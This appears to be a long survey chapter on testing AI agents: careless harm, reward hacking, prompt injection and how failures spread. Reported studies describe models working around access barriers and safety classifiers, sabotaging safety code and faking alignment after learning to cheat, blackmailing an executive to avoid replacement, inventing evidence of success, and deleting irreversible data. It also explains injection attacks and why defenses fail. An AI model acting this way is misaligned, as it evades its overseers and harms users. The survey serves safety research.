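An agent that finds a gap in its instructions can ask about it or guess. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from SWE-bench problem reports. They compared agents given the full report, the shortened report, or the shortened report and a simulated user who knew the missing details and could answer questions. Agents were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they often guessed when they should have asked. Those that did ask got useful details and performed up to 74% better than agents that could not ask.

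A good test also has to include tasks with clear instructions, because otherwise an agent that always asks for clarification would get the highest score. The consequences of a wrong guess matter too, since a programmer can discard a bad patch but a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

OpenAI measured this kind of harm in simulated offices with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks combined ambiguous instructions with similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the agent when it must pause for the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of harmful outcomes.

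| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

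The policy helped the less careful model most, especially with payments, where it is obvious when to ask. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. An agent that doesn't realize it is about to share the wrong file has no reason to stop and ask.

### Simulated workplaces

Researchers began testing whether agents cause harm through carelessness before they had realistic software for the agents to use. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent asks to transfer money, the model invents a plausible reply from the bank. This let the researchers test agents with 36 sets of tools without building any of them. In the 144 test cases, the user means well but leaves out something important, and a second language model judges whether the agent's actions were risky. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. When people reviewed the failures,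 they judged that 68.8% could really happen.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) gives agents a real browser, file system, command line and messaging program inside a sealed environment. Its 350-plus tasks include simulated colleagues and customers, some with bad intentions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in 51.2% of the tasks where it got far enough to do harm, and o3-mini in 72.7%. These figures combine cases where the agent was careless with cases where it obeyed someone who wanted harm done.

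*OS-Harm* (2025) divides its 150 desktop tasks into three groups: harmful requests, tasks with planted instructions, and ordinary requests on which the agent might do damage by itself. The models complied with many of the harmful requests but only occasionally did something unsafe on the ordinary ones.

Pressure to meet a target can make ordinary requests more dangerous. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents in 40 workplace scenarios where the easy way to hit a performance target is to break a legal, ethical or safety rule. Each scenario has one version in which the user orders the result outright and another in which the agent is only under pressure to achieve it. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models in the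 study, had the highest rate. When the researchers later asked models to judge the same actions, the models often identified them as wrong, much as o3 had disowned its own plan.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that agents have improved greatly but that the problem is not solved. In office tasks where the agent ran into a barrier, such as a message denying it access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another test, where a second model had just refused a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never tried. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them. The barriers mostly involved low stakes, and OpenAI switched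 off the outside safeguards that would have stopped many of the attempts.

τ-bench, described earlier, is a milder version of the same test, since its agents sometimes broke airline rules to please a customer.

### Training on tasks that allow cheating

Reward hacking in training might matter even on trivial tasks, because a model could learn something more general from being rewarded for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early with the exit code that signals success.

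At about the same point in training, other misconduct also increased, although nobody had trained the model for it. The model deceived people, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imaginary attackers. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training on chats then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

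The experiment shows that learning to cheat can cause wider misconduct. It does not show how often this happens in normal training, because MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the tricks and picked tasks on which the tricks worked.

Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. With this last method, the model still learned to cheat on the training tasks in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to associate success with breaking rules. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why the method works and that later experiments exposed gaps in it.

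The most straightforward remedy is to make tasks harder to exploit. Thaman cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The measures were simple, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, and agents completed as many tasks as before. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions, so a low rate may hold only when agents can solve the task honestly.

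Punishing detected cheating during training can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop, because it still earns the reward whenever the detector misses something. METR therefore recommends using detectors to find weaknesses in the scoring code, then fixing the code.

### How far test results apply elsewhere

Many of these scenarios are arguably contrived, because researchers had to plant the answer file, contradict the test or make rule-breaking the easy option. METR concedes that its Alzheimer's prompt was artificial in a way o3 could probably detect, and OpenAI says its rates do not describe normal use.

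But researchers found some of the cheating without looking for it. Gui and the *Maco-RL* researchers were building training tasks when they noticed models retrieving the answers. AISI once set up an exercise incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The incident reports show that agents have also misbehaved outside tests.

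Developers can get closer to normal conditions by having a new model redo real work. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found a very low rate of serious flags, roughly half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs during internal use. The share of tasks affected can be higher, because a long task contains many outputs. If a task took 200 outputs and the problem occurred at random, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of tasks.

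Asking a model what it would do is much cheaper than building a workplace, and many safety tests do only that. One such test describes a babysitter and offers a choice between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents, for four reasons:

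- Input: a questionnaire states the morally important facts in a few lines, while an agent may have to notice them among emails, files and chat messages.
- Output: the model picks from a short list, while an agent assembles its conduct from small steps that may each look harmless.
- Interaction: the model answers once, while an agent reacts to the results of its own actions.
- Processing: the harness adds memory, planning and other instructions, which change how the model reasons.

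They support this with studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They also cite the Anthropic experiment, in which safety training improved the model's behavior in chats but not in its work as an agent. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. Much of it compares chats with agents in general, whereas a direct test would give a model the same situation both as a question and as a task. METR's experience with o3 is closer to such a test, because the model rejected the plan it had just produced.

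Questionnaires can still show whether a model knows a rule, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt tests that claim no more than that. Their argument also limits what tests in a simulated workplace can prove, since an agent that behaves well in one harness may behave differently in another.

The hardest problem is that a model may notice it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into.

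Models that notice they are being tested don't always behave better. Gui found that some models recognized the test environment and kept searching for the answer. METR has suggested that a model may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. Tests could therefore make a model's behavior look better or worse than it is in real use, depending on the model and the task.

This makes GPT-6 Astra's good results harder to interpret. A model would leave the planted target alone if it had learned either to respect limits or to recognize planted targets. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. In June, METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults were so easy to see. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible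 faults might have learned to evade detection, and that outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

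## Tests with hostile input

An agent that respects its user's wishes can still do harm if someone else manages to give it orders. In a prompt injection, that person hides the orders in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. For example, a hotel's web page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to add a pancake recipe to its answer. If a user asks for the hotel's check-in time and the agent replies "3 p.m." followed by the recipe, it has treated part of the page as an order. An attacker could use the same method to give the agent harmful orders.

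The attack works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Ordinary database software can accept a command and a customer's text through separate channels, so a name typed into a form can't become a command. An agent's model receives instructions and data in one input and has to infer which parts to follow.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker never talks to the model but places text in something the model looks up. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that Bing Chat, when it read the page open in Microsoft's browser, could follow instructions invisible to the person viewing the page. They compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code, and warned that an injection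 could spread like a computer worm through assistants that both read and send email. Qi and colleagues cite a later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

### Measuring usefulness and security together

An agent that ignores every email is immune to injected emails, but it is also useless as an email assistant. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, therefore measured both qualities in one test. They simulated an office, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency, wrote 97 user tasks, and paired each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases. In one travel case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and the planted text asks for the most expensive hotel in Paris. The test has three measures:

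- Benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack: the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success: the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that books both hotels fails on the second measure and counts as a success for the attacker on the third. An agent that gets confused and books nothing fails only on the second. Debenedetti and colleagues used a conventional program to check the final state of the bank or booking system, rather than a language model, because an injection that fools the agent might fool a model acting as judge too.

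In AgentDojo's original tests, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. One generic attack message succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it used the right names for the user and the model, and in about 23% when it got either name wrong. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried, so a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo checks for this by also giving agents the attacker's goals as ordinary requests. The paper counts more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks in the benchmark.

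### Public contests

Attack messages that researchers write in advance are a mild test, and some larger tests have let the public attack the agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded much more often than attacks typed directly to the agent, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. Only about 3.4% of all attempts caused violations, so these averages can't be shares of all attempts.

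Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest with a $40,000 prize pool that tested only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final answer. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

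Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Overall, attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But each attack had only one turn to work, and a more skilled attacker might have done better, so the rates are not an upper bound for attacks in general.

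The 0.5% also measures how hard it is to find a working attack, which is different from how often that attack works once found. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions in general.

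### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Applied to attacks, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 1,000.

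Real attempts may not be independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. If some situations are much harder to attack than others, the overall rate will rise more slowly, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens an agent's success curve.

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the second effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would give 38% and 99%. A simple mixture fits much better. Suppose the model is immune in 37% of situations, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the rest. The rate after n attempts is then

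0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.075)^n],

or 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures can't show whether the resistant situations are truly immune or would give way after thousands of attempts.

Anthropic's results for later models vary widely with the setting. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

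| Model and setting | Attempts or scenarios | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
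| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The same model could resist every attack in one setting and fail most of the time in another, so a single score means little without the setting and the number of attempts. The trend is still encouraging. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect attacks.

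Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, does report successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its test uses longer business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, in which an agent may read much more outside text.

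### Why earlier defenses failed

Many defenses looked nearly perfect when their designers tried them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against adaptive attacks, in which a person or program tries some texts on the defended system and uses the most promising ones to write the next round. Ten of the defenses were for prompt injection and two were mainly for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the designers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.

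Defenses with very different designs failed in this way. Two changed the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three detectors that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Detectors miss attacks because an injected request can look like an ordinary office note, and making a detector stricter also blocks more harmless text.

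Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks can show only that it stops those attacks. Designers often train or adjust a defense on similar examples, and an attacker can choose others. Image recognition researchers had learned this years earlier, when simple variants of known attacks broke one published defense after another. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments cannot prove a defense robust and can show at most that a serious effort to break it failed.

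The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues had advantages that many real attackers lack, including plenty of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. A defense that makes attacks require substantial resources may be enough to protect a low-value target. But in a contest with more than 500 participants, people with limited information also broke every defense they tried. On a shared set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

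*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed test is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses against indirect prompt injection more than half of the time. Defenses that last tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

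### Limiting what an injection can do

Training a model to ignore injected orders helps, as the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests, but it sets no limit on what a cleverer attacker can achieve. A second family of defenses uses ordinary software to restrict the consequences of injections that still fool the model.

AgentDojo includes a simple defense against prompt injection called a tool filter. The model reads the user's request and chooses the tools it needs before it sees any outside text. If the user wants a summary of her emails, the agent gets the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so an injected order to forward her messages can't succeed. On GPT-4o, the filter cut the success rate of the strongest attack to 7.5%.

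In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. If all of the 7.5% of attacks that still succeeded with the filter came from those cases, the attack worked in 7.5/17 = 44% of them, about as often as the generic message worked on GPT-4o with no defense. The filter would then have blocked every attack that needed an extra tool and had no effect on the rest. Better wording might raise the success rate, but not above 17%, because the agent would lack the tools for the other attacks. This limit holds only if the model selects no unnecessary tools, and a real attacker could choose a goal that suits the tools available.

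Defenses differ in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. A detector gave similar protection, cutting the attack success rate to 8%, but its false alarms stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several other defenses improved performance when there was no attack, perhaps because these defenses emphasized the user's request. Under attack, agents with any of the defenses still lost 15% to 20% of their utility. The tool filter doesn't suit tasks in which the agent can't determine in advance which tools it will need, such as when the user asks it to do whatever an email requests.

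A stricter design could handle some of those tasks. A planning model would see only trusted text, send jobs to isolated models that read the untrusted material, and pass on their results without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test this design, so their results don't show how much usefulness an agent would lose under it. They point out that it would still fail if the attacker only wanted to change an answer. Text in a hotel listing could lead an isolated model to recommend that hotel, and the planner would pass on the recommendation.

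*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports using checks outside the model. Its automated attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models with nine different defensive setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are unusually easy to protect this way because a developer can specify exactly what the filter must block, but no comparable filter can recognize a biased hotel recommendation.

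### Accidents and opponents

An agent's reliability under accidental faults is a poor guide to its resistance to attack. A reliability test estimates the agent's average failure rate on the inputs the tester happens to draw, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs most likely to make it fail. An agent that fails on one web page in a million has a very low average failure rate, but an attacker who discovers why it fails on that page can make more pages like it. Consistency can also help the attacker, because an attack that works once against a consistent agent will keep working.

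The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with tool faults. But a timeout or server error shows the agent that something is wrong, while an injected instruction arrives in a tool result that otherwise looks normal.

General capability doesn't predict resistance to attack well either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found a weak correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The contest included only 13 models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and within the Claude family the more capable models were harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

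## Studies of how errors start and spread

A failed test doesn't show which step went wrong or why the agent carried on, so some researchers read the trajectories of failed runs and mark where each error began and how it affected the result. Others run controlled experiments in which they plant an error or change how a team of agents works, then measure the effect.

### Reading a failed run

Wang and colleagues use the run described earlier, in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", to show what an annotator should record:

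- Origin: the agent chose to rename an account, which was outside its permitted actions, instead of searching the company directory.
- Propagation: it sent the question to a different colleague, and from then on believed that it had asked Alex.
- Evidence: two of the results it received showed the mistake.
- Detection and response: none.
- Symptom: 81 turns of waiting, until the run ended with no code copied and no server started.

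The waiting is the most visible part of this failure, but a rule against long waits would have ended the run sooner without correcting the name on the account.

The symptoms of an error appear late when everything the agent does next is consistent with it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's history.

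Since annotation depends on judgment, researchers usually have two people label the same runs and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.75. A high κ means that the readers apply the rules in the same way, but they can still share a mistake, especially if both start from the same draft.

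### Labels for failed teams

Much of this research concerns teams of agents that divide a task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways in which such teams fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the dataset behind MAST contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) reports an agreement between annotators of κ = 0.88.

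MAST sorts failures into three groups. The first covers failures caused by the system's design, such as an agent disobeying the task description or repeatedly repeating a step. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or failing to ask for clarification. The third covers verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but these figures come from just over 200 runs, apparently an earlier version of the dataset.

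Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove these failures, because a badly organized team can fail even when its members are capable. Their list of 14 failures reflects the teams they studied, which shared an orchestrator (an agent that directs the others) and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of these failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records.

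Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked a narrower question: which agent made the error that sank the run, and at which step? Their corpus, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams that were answering questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that would result if agent i had acted correctly at step t and the later steps had followed correctly from there. The error at that step is decisive if

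Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

Three experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, but nobody ran the corrected trajectories. The work took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels until they had discussed them. The definition also generously assumes that the agents would have done everything right after the correction.

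Zhang and colleagues then tried to automate the work. Their best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best method for finding the step where the error occurred was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, but newer models also do poorly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none found the first mistake in more than a third of failed coding or terminal runs.

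Early mistakes are the hardest to find. *TrajAudit* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing coding agents, reports accuracy of 19% to 26% for errors in the first fifth of a run and 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. When the tool chose the wrong step, it chose one after the actual error 81% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found a similar pattern for Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator and specialists in web browsing, files and code, with accuracy of 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last. If the plan is bad from the start, there are no good steps to compare the bad ones with, so a reader tends to notice only where the plan visibly fails.

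Human annotators can miss errors too. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had blocked a request and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Those agents may well have made real mistakes earlier, but a tool trained to reproduce the labels would learn to overlook the crash.

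### Early faults and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues applied their own scheme to 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the MAST data. For the annotation, a separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields. There is no measure of how well people would agree with its annotations. The non-random sample consists of 20 pilot runs, chosen to cover a range of lengths, and the batches that the researchers completed within their budget. They left out seven very long runs.

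In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never done. Another 11% involved misread or dropped results.

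The AI chose the same step as the human experts in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, that step usually contained a wrong assumption in a plan, which the experts' step then acted on. This gives some reassurance about the AI's labels, though it is easy to excuse such disagreements by citing a different definition of an error's origin.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs make up 88% of the 68.

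An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). A response, usually a retry or a new plan, occurred in 34 runs, including some where no agent or tool had clearly identified the error. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the same loop returned in another form.

The complete absence of successful repairs partly reflects how Wang and colleagues chose which faults to record. They recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fault that an agent had fully repaired could hardly qualify. The agents did repair some errors. In most of the 11 runs where the AI chose a later step than the experts, the experts' step was a real mistake that the agents later fixed. The 88% figure has a similar limitation, because a sample of failures leaves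 out every run that succeeded because an agent used the evidence.

The results also show that it is hard to infer an error's cause from its symptom. The AI assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, but a developer couldn't tell from that label what the verifier should have checked. Of these runs, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with something made up, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread result and two with a defective brief.

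### Agents that recover and agents that don't

Zhao and colleagues studied successes as well as failures. They collected 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed, using seven models and three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. The reviewers agreed closely (κ = 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for timing), but working from the same draft may have brought their answers closer together.

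One study marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Agents often had less time to recover than those medians suggest. The median time for recovery was one step, and in 39% of failed runs there was none. These moments were judged in hindsight, and an agent that never recovered might still have been able to.

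In 58% of failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment for 9%. One agent saw a message that `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and put the folder somewhere else. It never properly tested that assumption and based the rest of the run on it.

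Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one mistake. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). When signals appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison with their sample, but it supports their view that whether agents use evidence of an error matters more than whether they have it. The measured gap is probably too large, though, because responses in failed runs counted only if they came before the point of no recovery, which agents often reached quickly.

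Most failing agents kept working after the point of no recovery, and only 18% stopped soon afterward. In 26% of failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success and invented evidence for it. Agents usually began inventing evidence at or after the point of no recovery, so the behavior looks more like a reaction to failure than a cause of it.

Rahman and colleagues studied a larger set of 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from a benchmark of biological data analysis. They released 1,423 of the runs as TRAVERSE, a benchmark for programs that locate mistakes. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. They agreed well on whether there was one (κ = 0.77) and on where it was (κ = 0.73).

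After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, but results varied widely with the kind of work. On SWE-bench, agents failed to notice 76% of their mistakes but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems the agents had missed. On Terminal-Bench, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues describe these comparisons as directional because they rest on smaller samples.

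In about 43% of the failed runs, readers found no single turning point, and the failure built up through several weak decisions. Zhao et al. and Wang et al. looked for one main fault in every failed run, so their methods were bound to overstate how often a single mistake causes failure.

Errors also came in clusters. On SWE-bench, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread, but a mixture of easy and hard runs could produce much the same numbers. Suppose that nine runs in ten have an error rate of 1% per step, the tenth has a rate of 50%, and no error has any effect on the next. The chance of a wrong step is then

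(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 43%

after a wrong step, and 3.6% after a correct one. The same problem complicated the dispute over hazard rates. Rahman and colleagues have some further evidence, because a language model that read the runs classed a growing share of mistakes as consequences of earlier ones, from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last. That is still a reader's judgment of cause.

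They also found harm in runs that had passed. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test scored the run as solved. An audit of the whole collection found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible.

### Planted errors and the structure of teams

Researchers who plant an error know where it started and can trace how it spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a false statement into the instructions of a team's first agent and counted how many agents adopted it. In teams that passed work along a chain, the error spread one agent at a time.

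In the accompanying model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error when more of its colleagues hold it. In a simplified version, if each colleague independently has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, three colleagues together have a 49% chance. A densely connected team can therefore turn one agent's mistake into a consensus. But the planted statement was in an agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, so an ordinary mistake in a colleague's message may not spread as easily.

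Kim and colleagues varied team structure. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

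The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

| Structure | Average success | Error amplification in the run records | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
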